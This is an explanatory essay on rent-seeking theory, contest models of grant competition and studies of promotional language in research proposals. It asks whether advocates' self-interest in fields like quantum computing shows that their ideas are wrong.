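# Rent-seeking as an explanation for hype in emerging technologies, and why it does not settle whether the ideas are correct

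## The argument from rent-seeking and the terms it uses

Rent-seeking is spending money or effort to capture income that a privilege, subsidy or restriction creates, instead of producing something of value. Economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to explain why monopolies, tariffs and import licences cost a country more than the standard calculations showed. Critics of fashionable technologies now use it to explain hype. In its everyday form, their argument is that the people who promote a technology profit from the excitement, so they exaggerate, so the technology is bogus. Critics often make this argument about quantum computing, and they have also made it about molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

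The argument has three steps:

1. Advocates exaggerate. (An advocate is anyone who argues publicly for a technology, whether or not they gain by it.)
2. Rent-seeking explains why they exaggerate.
3. Therefore the idea is wrong.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To show exaggeration, a critic has to compare what advocates say with what the evidence supports. To show that rent-seeking explains it, the critic needs to know who gains what, and whether they would have spoken differently without the gain. To show that the idea is wrong, the critic needs evidence about the technology itself, including its physics, costs and customers.

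So someone can accept that there is exaggeration and greed and still think well of the technology. Jeffrey Funk, who taught the economics of new technologies at the National University of Singapore, comes close to this position in Scientific American's *The Downside of Tech Hype*. He blames hype on the professional incentives of venture capitalists, entrepreneurs, consultants and universities. He complains that university press offices imply a product is close when the researchers know it is years or decades away. But he also lists fusion, gene editing and quantum computing among the technologies that could change the world if their cost and performance problems are solved.

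### What a rent is

In economics, "rent" usually means a payment beyond what it takes to keep a person or resource in its present use, according to David Henderson's encyclopedia entry at Econlib. Economists took the term from David Ricardo, and it has little to do with the rent paid on a flat.

Suppose a city caps the number of taxi licences. A licensed driver clears $60,000 a year, and the driver's best alternative job is equally pleasant and pays $45,000. The driver would keep driving for anything over $45,000, so $15,000 of the income is rent. The cap creates this rent, because without the cap more drivers would enter and fares would fall until the gap closed.

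In a Macmillan textbook, Krugman and Wells calculate the rent per ride for the same case. A quota limits the city to 8 million rides a year. At that quantity, riders will pay $6 for a ride that drivers would supply for $4. The $2 difference is the rent, which totals $16 million a year across the city. It is a return on owning the licence rather than on driving, since an owner who leases the licence out collects the $2, and an owner who drives the taxi gives up that lease income.

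Rent-seeking is spending resources to gain or protect a rent, as when a would-be driver hires a lawyer to influence the licensing board, or existing drivers pay for a campaign against issuing more licences. This spending provides no additional rides. Merely receiving a rent, as in the example so far, is not rent-seeking because it uses up no resources.

### Tullock and Krueger

Gordon Tullock had the idea first, in a 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. He wanted to explain why economists, who had denounced monopoly for decades, found almost no harm from it when they began to measure it in the 1950s. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reproduces two estimates of the harm for the United States, 0.07 percent and 0.01 percent of national product. The standard method counted only the loss from purchases people did not make because of the high price.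 It treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer to the monopolist, and so not as a loss to society.

Tullock replied that firms spend real resources to win the transfer. In his example, a firm makes almost no profit under competition but would make $100 if its rivals disappeared. If it can drive them out for $99, it will. Its accounts then show a profit of $1, so the monopoly looks harmless even though the firm spent $99 to get it. He applied the same reasoning to firms that lobby for a tariff, and to thieves. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, explains the comparison with theft. A burglary only moves wealth from victim to burglar, but the prospect of burglaries leads people to put labour and money into burgling, and then into protection against it.

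By Tullock's account, the *American Economic Review* rejected the article as wrong, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it as already well known, and the *Southern Economic Journal* rejected it as wrong. It eventually appeared in a new and rather obscure journal. Seven years later, the *American Economic Review* published what Tullock considered essentially the same theory, by an economist who had not seen his version.

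Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studies import licences in developing countries and includes a formal model and estimates of the rents. She pointed out that when a government allocates licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm with idle machines may still build more plant to get more licences. She estimated that rents in India in 1964 were worth 7.3 percent of national income, with most of that coming from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she used a sample of imports that cost 1,443 million lira to land, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She allowed the wholesalers a 50 percent markup and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, this was about 15 percent of national product.

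These figures measure the value of the prizes, which equals the waste only if people spend that full value competing for them, as they do in Krueger's model. She had not directly observed how hard people competed, and argued instead that it would be surprising if nobody fought over sums that large. That is a reasonable inference, and later economists built contest models, in which rivals put in effort to raise their chance of winning a fixed prize, partly to find out when that inference holds. Similarly, when a critic points to the billions going into some new technology, the amount shows that people could gain by exaggerating, but not how much they exaggerated.

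### Profit-seeking, fraud and honest mistakes

Entrepreneurs also want to earn more than their next best option pays, and economists do not object to that. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, follows James Buchanan in distinguishing profit-seeking from rent-seeking by its effects. Profit-seeking creates new products or moves resources to better uses, while rent-seeking uses up resources in a contest over who gets what. Henderson limits rent-seeking to the pursuit of government favours and would have preferred to call it "privilege seeking". He notes that an employee who asks for a raise is literally seeking a rent, but the employer is free to refuse, and this is not what economists mean by the term.

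A physicist who lobbies a parliament for a national research programme may well be rent-seeking by Henderson's standard, while a founder who pitches to a venture capitalist looks more like the employee asking for a raise. Some economists stretch the term beyond government. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, find rents in university life, journal space and clubs of authors who cite one another. Tollison doubts that most private examples count, because the competitors usually produce something of value. The charge therefore fits grants and political favours better than investment, though critics of hype tend to apply it to all three.

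In *Rent Seeking: Some Conceptual Problems and Implications*, Pasour (1987) argues that nobody can identify rent-seeking waste without applying their own standard of value, and that lobbying for an activity need not be wasteful if the activity is a proper job for the state. Likewise, if a government spends well by funding a research machine, the effort that went into persuading it was not obviously wasted. A critic who calls the persuasion rent-seeking *because* the machine is worthless has assumed the conclusion. It is more defensible to say that advocates have an interest, meaning a gain in money, career, status or power that depends on other people believing them, but this can be true whether the machine is good or bad.

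Fraud differs from rent-seeking because it requires a deliberate falsehood. The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, gives the example of Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes's blood-testing company, which fabricated claims about what its technology could do. Krueger observed that most rent seekers do not see themselves as such, and that firms generally seek rents alongside ordinary production. Hillman and Long add that the winners tend to credit their success to their own effort and competence. An advocate's sincere denial of rent-seeking is therefore weak evidence against it.

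Other people are just wrong. A retired engineer with no money or reputation at stake may forecast a fusion power station within ten years and be wrong by thirty years. A laboratory director whose budget depends on fusion may make the same forecast and believe it just as firmly. We cannot conclude that the director's interest produced the forecast, because the director may have made the same mistake as the engineer.

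### Two meanings of "hype"

Writers on hype disagree about whether the word implies exaggeration. Intemann defines hype as communication that inappropriately exaggerates the positive side of some science, and says it can happen without any intention to mislead or any strictly false sentence. She discusses a 2016 *Washington Post* story about a stem-cell treatment, whose headline described "stunned" Stanford researchers and a stroke patient who could walk again. The trial had eighteen patients, and its design could test safety but not whether the treatment worked. Although the article said this, Intemann thinks readers would still have come away believing the evidence for the treatment was stronger than it was. *The hype effect*, an experiment on how audiences react to AI news videos, also defines hype by "exaggeration or amplification".

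Other definitions of hype do not require exaggeration. Meyer, Pollock and colleagues (2023), in *How Media Hype Affects Our Physics Teaching*, define hype as any optimistic coverage of an emerging technology that aims to create excitement. They place it on a spectrum from scientifically well-founded prediction to absurdity, and their example at the well-founded end is the prediction that quantum computers will break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Roberson, in the thesis *Can hype be a force for good?*, describes hype as visions and stories that carry optimistic or pessimistic expectations and help to attract money and political support. In a journal article with the same main title, though, Roberson gives a much less neutral definition, "simplified and sensationalised science".

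A critic who says "this is hype" in the first, stronger sense is asserting that something in the promotion is false. In the second, weaker sense, the critic is saying only that people are promoting the thing enthusiastically, and everything they say may be accurate. Critics make a mistake when they establish hype in the weaker sense, by pointing to glowing headlines, and then draw a conclusion that requires the stronger one. Researchers can make the same mistake. Intemann notes that some studies detect hype by counting how often news reports mention benefits and risks. This method would classify accurate reporting as hype if a technology's benefits really were larger or more likely than its risks.

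The strong sense of "hype" is more useful here. In this sense, hype is promotion that presents a technology as more certain, more useful or nearer than the evidence supports. It implies something false, but the falsehood may be small. If the evidence suggests that a new battery has a 30 percent chance of working and its maker calls it a sure thing, the claim is false, but the battery may still work.

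### Four claims inside "the idea"

Critics who conclude that "the idea is wrong" often don't specify which idea they mean. Advocates of a technology usually make four claims at once: that it is physically possible (principle), that someone can build it at an acceptable cost (engineering), that it will arrive by a certain date (timing), and that it will be useful (use).

Take an invented product, a window pane that makes electricity from the difference in temperature between a warm room and a cold street.

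| Claim | What the maker says | How it turns out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A temperature difference can drive a current | True, and physicists have known it since the 1820s |
| Engineering | The pane will cost little more than ordinary double glazing | True: it costs a tenth more |
| Timing | Most new houses will have it within five years | False: it takes twenty |
| Use | It will power the house | False: it will power a few sensors |

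You don't need to know who owns shares in the company to work out that the device would produce too little electricity to be useful. On a cold night, about 30 watts of heat leak through each square metre of good glazing, and a device of this kind might turn 1 percent of that into electricity. Ten square metres of window would then give 3 watts, while a house draws several hundred on average.

Now let the founder lobby for a building code that makes the pane compulsory. This is rent-seeking by anyone's definition, and the brochures about powering the house are hype in the strong sense. A critic who says both things is right. If the critic goes on to say that the pane is bogus, that is right about the brochure and wrong about the physics, and a grower who wants sensors in a remote greenhouse might sensibly buy a few. (To reject the physics because of the lobbying would be an instance of the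 genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from when the origin has no bearing on its truth.)

The four claims also depend on one another in a particular order. If nature forbids the device, nobody can build it, no date is right and there is nothing to use. But a missed date refutes only the date, and the device may still arrive and be worth having. Critics are most often right about dates and uses, where advocates promise most freely, but being right about those does not refute the principle. Science Media Centre Spain's *How to spot hype in a scientific field* describes fields that look revolutionary and then fade after years of promise, but adds that more often than not they lead to modest advances in the long run. Such a field has fallen short of the benefit its advocates promised, and perhaps missed their date, but the advances show that it did not fail on principle.

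## How competition for research money produces rent-seeking

Krueger assumed that rivals for an import licence would spend its full value trying to get it. In 1980 Tullock published a simple contest model that shows when this is likely. The model applies to laboratories competing for a grant as well as to firms competing for a licence.

### The Tullock contest

Suppose *n* equal teams compete for a prize worth *V* to the winner after the costs of doing the work. Each team decides how much to spend on winning, and no team gets its spending back. A team's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so a team that accounts for a quarter of the spending wins a quarter of the time.

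Write *x* for one team's spending and *S* for the combined spending of the others. The team's expected gain is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*

Each extra dollar raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. The team should stop when the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, and differentiating the first term shows that this happens when

*V* × *S*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1

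In equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own spending, equal teams spend equal amounts. So *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and total spending is *nx*. Putting these into the condition gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

Together the *n* teams spend *n* times as much, which is (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

With five teams and a $10 million prize, each team spends $1.6 million and all five spend $8 million. A one-in-five chance of $10 million is worth $2 million, so each team's expected gain is $400,000. They would all do better if they agreed to spend only $100,000 each, since each would still have a one-in-five chance. But any one of them could break the agreement, spend $1.6 million, and have a four-in-five chance of winning.

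The competitors use up more of the prize as their number grows. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, put the share used up at 50 percent with two competitors and 90 percent with ten. If the biggest spender always wins, the competitors use up the whole prize on average, even if there are only two. Krueger's assumption is therefore reasonable for a crowded contest, or for one where a small lead in spending decides the result.

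The amount teams spend depends only on the value of the prize, *V*, and the number of teams, *n*. Five teams with sound designs for a fusion reactor would spend $8 million between them, and so would five teams with designs for a perpetual motion machine, if a funder offered them the same prize and couldn't tell the difference. Heavy spending on winning is therefore no evidence that an idea is sound or unsound.

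The formula can also overstate how much people spend. Tullock himself thought there was less rent-seeking than his theory predicted. One reason is that much lobbying is done by groups, and each member would rather leave the work to the others. Suppose two scientific fields, each with 1,000 laboratories, compete for a tax credit that only one field will get. The credit is worth $1 million to each laboratory in the winning field, or $1 billion in all. Hillman and Ursprung's formula for such contests predicts that the two fields together will spend only $500,000 on lobbying, because each laboratory ignores the gain to the other 999 in its field. A field with an effective trade association would spend more.

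The formula also does not distinguish wasted effort from useful effort. *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012) cites work by Baye and Hoppe on the conditions under which patent races and research tournaments are mathematically equivalent to the rent-seeking contest. Five companies might spend $8 million racing for a vaccine patent worth $10 million, but they would be spending it on experiments.

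### A model of grant competitions

A grant proposal has something in common with both lobbying and an experiment. The funder has little use for the proposal itself but uses it to judge which research to pay for. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) presents a model of this competition for funding.

Each researcher in the model has a project of scientific value *v*, which covers both the promise of the idea and the researcher's ability. The funder cannot observe *v*, only the strength *x* of each proposal, and it funds the top-ranked proposals up to a fixed share of the competing researchers, called the payline. A researcher who wins receives *v* plus a private reward *v*₀, such as promotion or prestige, that does not benefit the funder.

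Writing the proposal takes time away from research. This cost rises with the strength of the proposal. It falls with the value of the project, because Gross and Bergstrom assume that a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. Writing also sharpens ideas, so researchers recoup a fraction *k* of the cost, and the rest is waste. Each researcher chooses the strength that maximises

(*v*₀ + *v*) × (chance of funding) − (1 − *k*) × (cost of writing)

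In the simplest case, a panel ranks proposals without error. Researchers whose projects fall below a certain value don't apply, because a competitive proposal would take more effort than the grant is worth to them. Everyone above that value writes a proposal of the same strength, at which the grant is barely worth the effort for the applicant with the least valuable project. If the funder cuts the number of awards, the threshold rises. The projects that still get money are better on average, but each winner has to write a stronger proposal.

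For their illustrations, Gross and Bergstrom let project values run from 0.25 to 1, with poor projects common and excellent ones rare, and set the cost of writing at *x*²/*v*. With an error-free panel, their formulas then give these averages per funded project:

| Share funded | Value of the science | Waste with no private reward | Waste with a private reward of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
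| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

In the last case, the time researchers spend writing proposals displaces more science than the grants fund. The private reward causes this loss because it leads researchers to put more work into their proposals without changing who wins. Even with no private reward, the amount of science lost approaches the amount funded as the number of awards falls towards one among many applicants. Panels that make mistakes reduce the problem somewhat, since researchers with excellent projects have less reason to keep polishing their proposals.

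These numbers are illustrative. Gross and Bergstrom did not estimate them from data on any real programme. More generally, they find that competitions become inefficient when good projects far outnumber awards, and that private rewards make the inefficiency worse.

The fraction *k* has no effect on the waste in this model, because when writing becomes more useful to researchers, they write more until they have wasted as much as before. Simplifying the forms may not help much either. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of one of its application forms, and researchers then spent more time on their applications. Gross and Bergstrom cite this as anecdotal support for their model, in which effort depends on the value of winning and the number of awards rather than on the format.

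### How much time researchers spend

A large survey of leading American universities, cited by Gross and Bergstrom, found that faculty spend 8 percent of their total time, and 19 percent of their research time, on grant proposals. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies from several disciplines and finds that one proposal takes about 25 to 50 days. If 10 to 25 percent of proposals succeed, researchers spend 100 to 500 days on proposals for every funded project. Most of these figures come from researchers' own estimates of their time, which may be wrong.

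Success rates are now lower than this in some places. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications in its latest round of grants for early-career researchers and will make 373 awards, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). If these applications also took 25 to 50 days each, researchers spent roughly 500 to 1,000 working days writing applications for every five-year grant awarded. They may have spent less, because language models now speed up the writing, and a rejected proposal can be useful elsewhere. In the United States, AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, made fewer research project grants in 2025 than in 2024, and fewer again in 2026.

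A high cost does not by itself make the writing wasteful, since the funder may learn something from it.

### Whether the effort reveals good ideas

In Tullock's contest, the funder learns nothing from the rivals' spending, because the rivals are all alike. In the grant model, the funder learns something from proposals, because researchers with good projects need less effort to write strong ones. These researchers also gain more from winning, because they care about the science. Researchers with weak projects drop out. But if a laboratory director wants only the promotion and can describe a poor project as fluently as a good one, neither difference holds, and the funder learns nothing about the project from a strong proposal.

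Much depends on whether good ideas are easier to write up. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, give an example where they may not be. One researcher wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset or agreed measure of success, and may need a year to create them. Another proposes to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The second proposal is easier to write, mainly because other people have already studied English. If panels keep choosing projects like the second, the small language will remain poorly studied.

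Language models may weaken the assumption further. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examines funded and unfunded proposals from two large American universities. At the NIH, proposals with heavy use of language models were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with light use, even after controls for the investigator. The paper found no significant link at the National Science Foundation. The NIH result could mean that the models made weak projects look strong, or equally that they helped researchers explain strong projects clearly. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no separate measure of project quality.

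Schweiger and colleagues report that studies find a weak relationship or none between a panel's ranking of proposals and the researchers' later publications and citations. The best rejected proposals do about as well on these measures as the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, so these results do not show that panels choose at random, but they do suggest that panels screen out bad proposals much better than they rank good ones. The effort that gets a sound proposal through this screening is then partly useful to the funder, while the effort that lifts one excellent proposal above another is closer to the spending in Tullock's contest.

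This is why Gross and Bergstrom suggest partial lotteries, in which a panel removes the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. In their model, a lottery for which 45 percent of applicants qualify wastes as much per funded project as a competition that funds 45 percent, even if only 15 percent win. In the table's terms, with no private reward, waste falls from 0.63 to 0.38 and the average value of the science falls from 0.81 to 0.66, so the net gain per project rises from 0.18 to 0.28. They knew of no empirical comparison of the two systems, so this advantage was theoretical when they wrote.

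### The public-choice case against science funding

Public choice economists assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do, and some assume the same of scientists. Hillman and Long point out that there is no objective test of a good economics paper, so reviewers may judge one by whether its author is a friend or has accepted the reviewers' work before. Outsiders who notice this keep quiet because they hope to become insiders.

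New ideas threaten the people already in charge of a field. *Academic Exclusion* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) observes that accepting a new idea makes a professor's existing knowledge less valuable and means rewriting lectures. One of its cases is the *American Economic Review*'s rejection of Tullock's article. By their account, the editor told Tullock that the article's central idea did not seem "significant enough", but accepted a paper on the same puzzle by Harvey Leibenstein, who blamed the missing losses on people working less hard or less efficiently than they could. Hillman and Ursprung suspect that the editor's politics influenced the decision, but this is hard to prove. Insiders who protect their position can keep out sound ideas as well as promote unsound ones.

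The biochemist Terence Kealey goes much further in *The Case against Public Science*, a 2013 essay in Cato Unbound, arguing that governments need not fund science at all. He cites Britain, which led the world economy in the nineteenth century with very little state support for research, and the United States, where private sources paid for $265 million of the $346 million spent on research and development in 1940. Long-run growth in both countries stayed near 2 percent a year after their governments began to spend heavily on research. Kealey also cites a 2003 OECD study of 21 economies, which found that private research raised growth between 1971 and 1998 but public research did not. He argues that the belief that science needs public money benefits economists, universities and defence contractors.

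The steady growth rates are weak evidence, because growth might have slowed without public research. The OECD result is harder to dismiss, and it surprised its own authors. But if knowledge spreads across borders, a country that pays for research also helps the countries it is being compared with, so a comparison between countries will miss much of the benefit. Kealey's list of beneficiaries adds nothing to either argument, because the growth figures would be equally strong or weak evidence if no economist had ever received a grant.

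### Replies from the economics of knowledge

The usual defence of public funding is that knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. In *Public Funding of Universities*, Toivanen (2026) explains that once an idea exists, it is best to let everyone use it, but then whoever paid for the research gets little of the return. Private investors therefore pay for too little research, especially basic research, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to predict. On this view, competitive grants help direct public money to the most promising projects, though Toivanen accepts that the competition has drawbacks.

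Kealey replies that imitation costs as much as invention. He cites a study of 48 products in which imitators paid on average 65 percent of what the original invention had cost, and he adds another 35 percent for the research a firm must do before it can understand what it is copying. But he gives no measurement for the 35 percent, which is exactly the amount needed to bring the total to 100.

Toivanen agrees that only people who do research can make good use of other people's research, but uses this as an argument for public funding. A country needs active researchers to understand discoveries made abroad, and those researchers teach what they know to students, who take it to employers throughout the economy. If a firm paid for this research and training, much of the benefit would go to other firms. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether private firms and donors would train and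 support enough researchers on their own.

The other contributors to Cato Unbound take different positions. Patrick Michaels supports the public-choice view, arguing that scientists need grants to advance and only the government provides enough of them, so scientists' agendas come to match the government's. Victoria Harden points to public work on cholera and AIDS and doubts that private actors would have responded as quickly. David Guston rejects the public-good argument but thinks governments must still do research because they have to regulate technologies and settle disputes about them.

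Even if Toivanen is right, the argument justifies funding research in general, not every programme's budget or the 50 days applicants might spend on a proposal. A government can be right to fund a field even if its researchers waste much effort competing for the money.

### When seeking research money is rent-seeking

A critic who calls a grant application rent-seeking first has to work out how much of the grant is rent, which is rarely the whole amount. If $9 million of a $10 million grant pays for equipment, and for salaries that the staff could earn elsewhere, only the other $1 million is rent. Tullock's formula then predicts that five equal teams will spend a total of $800,000 competing for it, instead of the $8 million they would spend if the whole grant were rent. Prestige and promotion can make the prize bigger, but the critic needs some evidence of what they are worth to the applicants.

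The critic also has to show that the applicants' effort produced little besides a better chance of winning. A pilot experiment done to impress a panel is still research, but a week spent on promotional wording probably isn't. Funders also have to choose between projects somehow, and some of the effort is needed for that. To show that the rest is waste, the critic needs a realistic alternative, such as a partial lottery or a fixed budget for each university, that would have funded science of similar value at a lower total cost.

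By this standard, a chemist is doing little or no rent-seeking if they spend a month on a proposal with a fair chance of success and would earn the same salary elsewhere. A university is doing a lot of it if it hires lobbyists to get its laboratory written into a budget without review, when other laboratories could do the same work for less. If a government buys a stake in a quantum-computing firm, we would need to know whether the firm got better terms than it needed to do the work, and what it spent to get them, to judge whether it was rent-seeking.

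## How much hype rent-seeking explains

The second step of the argument is that advocates exaggerate because they profit from it. The ideal test would compare what the same people say when their income depends on a claim and when it doesn't. Most of the evidence is less direct. Researchers have counted promotional words in grant proposals, compared funded proposals with rejected ones, and asked scientists why they hype. The results suggest that competition for funding encourages promotional language, but they don't show what share of hype it causes. Several other explanations also fit much of the same data.

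### Promotional words in grant proposals

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analysed the abstracts of 901,717 projects that the NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. They listed the adjectives whose frequency differed significantly between the first year and the last, and two of them read samples of each adjective's use in 2020. They classed an adjective as hype if more than 30 percent of its uses were promotional, meaning the writer could have deleted the word or chosen a more neutral one without changing the information in the sentence. 139 adjectives met this test, including "novel", "crucial" and "transformative".

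Of the 139 words, 130 became more common. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at about 6,000 per million words in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020, slightly more than double. Millar and colleagues also give an average increase of 1,378 percent. This is the average of the 130 words' separate percentage increases, not the increase in the total, and it is pushed up by words that were rare in 1985, such as "sustainable", which appeared once that year and rose by 25,157 percent.

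Part of the rise in promotional words is a change in which words are fashionable. "Important" and "major" became less common, and applicants used no more adjectives overall in 2020 than in 1985. The coders judged words by how they were used in 2020, so they would also have missed promotional words that were popular in 1985 and have since fallen out of use.

A more serious limitation is that a promotional word can be accurate, since some methods are novel and some needs are urgent. The counts therefore measure enthusiastic promotion, which is hype only in the weak sense. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) provides guidelines that help people label such words consistently, but people can agree on a label without knowing whether the claim goes beyond the evidence.

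Other studies come closer to measuring exaggeration. Millar and colleagues cite one that found that NIH applicants came to use "possibly" and "perhaps" less, and "demonstrate" and "establish" more. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) cites another, which compared the abstracts of psychiatric trials with the full papers and found that 30 percent of the abstracts made exaggerated claims.

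The NIH also uses this language in its calls for proposals. In a companion paper, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), Millar, Batalo and Budgell searched 16,495 of these calls and found 138 of the 139 words. The words' combined frequency rose by 41 percent between 1992 and 2020, and for 55 of them the trend matched the trend in grant abstracts. One call from 2020 asks applicants how they will continue to do "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". An applicant who then writes "transformative" may just be answering the question. But the matching trends are weak evidence of this, because any two things that rise over the same decades tend to correlate. Officials may also have picked up the words from applicants.

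The same language appears in published papers. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, examined 2,394,480 abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research and found that 133 of the 139 words had become more common. They suggest that researchers reuse phrases from their proposals when they write up the work.

But promotional words have also spread where large grants matter less. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) analysed 17 million papers published since 2000 and found that these words became more common in all 23 fields studied, including mathematics and philosophy. The rise accelerated in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Writing tools changed that year, while the rewards for winning a grant did not suddenly grow. In the four fields examined closely, abstracts with the most AI-associated vocabulary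 had about 30 percent more hype words than those with the least. Some of this overlap comes from the method, since both word lists include "groundbreaking".

### Whether promotional language wins grants

Millar and colleagues had only successful proposals, so they could not tell whether promotional language helps win funding. Peng and colleagues obtained the full text of funded and rejected proposals: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. A typical proposal contained about one promotional word per hundred. Peng and colleagues estimated how the chance of funding varied with the percentage of promotional words among applicants with similar publication records, previous grants, ages and writing styles.

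At the Danish foundation, one additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46 percent higher odds of funding. An increase that large would double the number of promotional words in a typical proposal. The estimated chance of funding rose from 11 percent for the least promotional proposals to 21 percent for the most promotional. The American proposals showed a similar pattern.

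*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same result for 9,096 medical proposals to the foundation and 2,439 to the NIH. Much of the data appears to be the same, so this is not an independent confirmation. The raw difference is small. Promotional words made up 1.02 percent of funded proposals to the foundation and 0.98 percent of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length. The paper's regression implies that an applicant who used 1.4 percent promotional words instead of the usual 1 percent, an increase of one standard deviation, would have had about a 20 percent chance of funding instead of 17 percent.

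This small difference doesn't rule out rent-seeking. In the contest model, equal rivals spend equal amounts and none gains an advantage. Likewise, if every applicant wrote "transformative" only to get the money, the word would be equally common in funded and rejected proposals.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the applicants who requested the most money used more promotional language than those who requested the least (1.1 percent of words against 0.9), and that the youngest used more than the oldest (1.2 against 0.8). We would expect both differences if people promote their work harder when they have more to gain. But expensive projects may really be more ambitious, and younger researchers learned to write proposals when this style was already common.

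None of this shows that the words cause the funding. Applicants with strong preliminary results may write more confidently, and panels may fund them because of the results. Good university grant offices may improve both the wording and the research plan. The researchers controlled for an applicant's record, but had no independent rating of how good each idea was.

Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words in the proposals with neutral synonyms, and a language model then rated the text of most proposals as less positive. This confirms that software rates the words as positive, but the experiment didn't measure their effect on review panels. A better experiment would randomly assign reviewers to read either a plain or a promotional version of the same proposal.

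### Whether promotional language is a sign of a bad idea

Peng and colleagues found a weak positive association between promotional language and innovativeness in proposals to the Danish foundation, the opposite of what we would expect if such language were a sign of a bad idea. They scored each proposal's innovativeness from its reference list, giving high scores to proposals that drew on journals other researchers rarely cite together. Each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with a score 1.4 points higher, compared with a median score of 8.

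They also followed the funded projects. Proposals with 2 percent promotional words led to papers in journals with an estimated average impact factor of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for proposals with 1 percent. (A journal's impact factor is roughly how often other researchers cite its recent papers.) Each additional percentage point was also associated with about one more paper. If promotional language had been helping weak projects win funding, we would expect the most promotional winners to do worse afterwards.

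These measures don't show that the ideas were right. A proposal that combined plasma physics with homeopathy would cite an unusual set of journals even if its ideas were wrong. Journals may also respond to promotional language, just as funders may. Stavrova and colleagues studied 136,615 papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and found that one additional percentage point of promotional words in the abstract (about two words) was associated with 9 percent more citations per year, after controls. Promotional language could therefore explain some of the later success that Peng and colleagues measured.

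The link with innovativeness also nearly disappears in published papers. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) used a similar reference-based score to measure novelty in 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers. The correlation between novelty and the share of the introduction spent promoting the paper's contribution was 0.05. The journal had accepted all of these papers, so few were likely to be very bad. Still, words like "groundbreaking" in a proposal give a critic very little evidence for or against the idea.

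### What quantum physicists say about hype

Word counts can't reveal motives, so Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre (2023), in *Hype in Science Communication*, asked scientists directly. In late 2022 they held five online focus groups with 24 quantum physicists working in the United Arab Emirates, from postdoctoral researchers to senior scientists. They recruited participants partly through their own contacts, and 22 of the 24 were men.

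When asked who produces hype, the participants named scientists themselves and large technology companies most often, and about equally often. Some blamed the marketing departments of research institutes, and a minority blamed start-ups or journalists. Most said the main reason for hype was funding. One said that a professor who wants a grant "has to jump on the hype train". Most admitted to adding hype to the papers they submitted to journals. They generally disliked the practice and blamed the academic system for it. The older participants, most of whom had secure careers, strongly rejected hype, while the younger ones were more pragmatic.

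A few participants said they speak differently in private than in public. One said that "when we talk among us, we are much more pessimistic", and gave the example of a technology that physicists privately expect in 20 years rather than five. Another, who was representing a research centre at a conference, said of quantum computing, "I couldn't say it won't work".

These statements are better evidence of self-interested exaggeration than any word count, because they describe people trying to gain support by saying things they don't believe. People rarely invent admissions that make them look bad. But this is a small group in one field and one country, and only a few mentioned private pessimism. In an earlier study that Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues cite, British and Australian academics also said that pressure to win funding led them to exaggerate the likely impact of their research, so the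 problem is probably not limited to quantum physics.

The private doubts they described were mainly about when the technology would arrive and what it would do. Someone who privately thinks a working machine is 20 years away still believes it will be built.

### Other explanations

The simplest alternative is that advocates mean what they say. People who spend years on a problem often overestimate its importance, whether or not they gain by it. If enthusiasm is sincere, private statements should match public ones, and forecasts should stay the same when forecasters are anonymous and paid for accuracy. The physicists who admitted to being more pessimistic among themselves fail this test, although physicists may also understate their hopes to colleagues to avoid looking naive.

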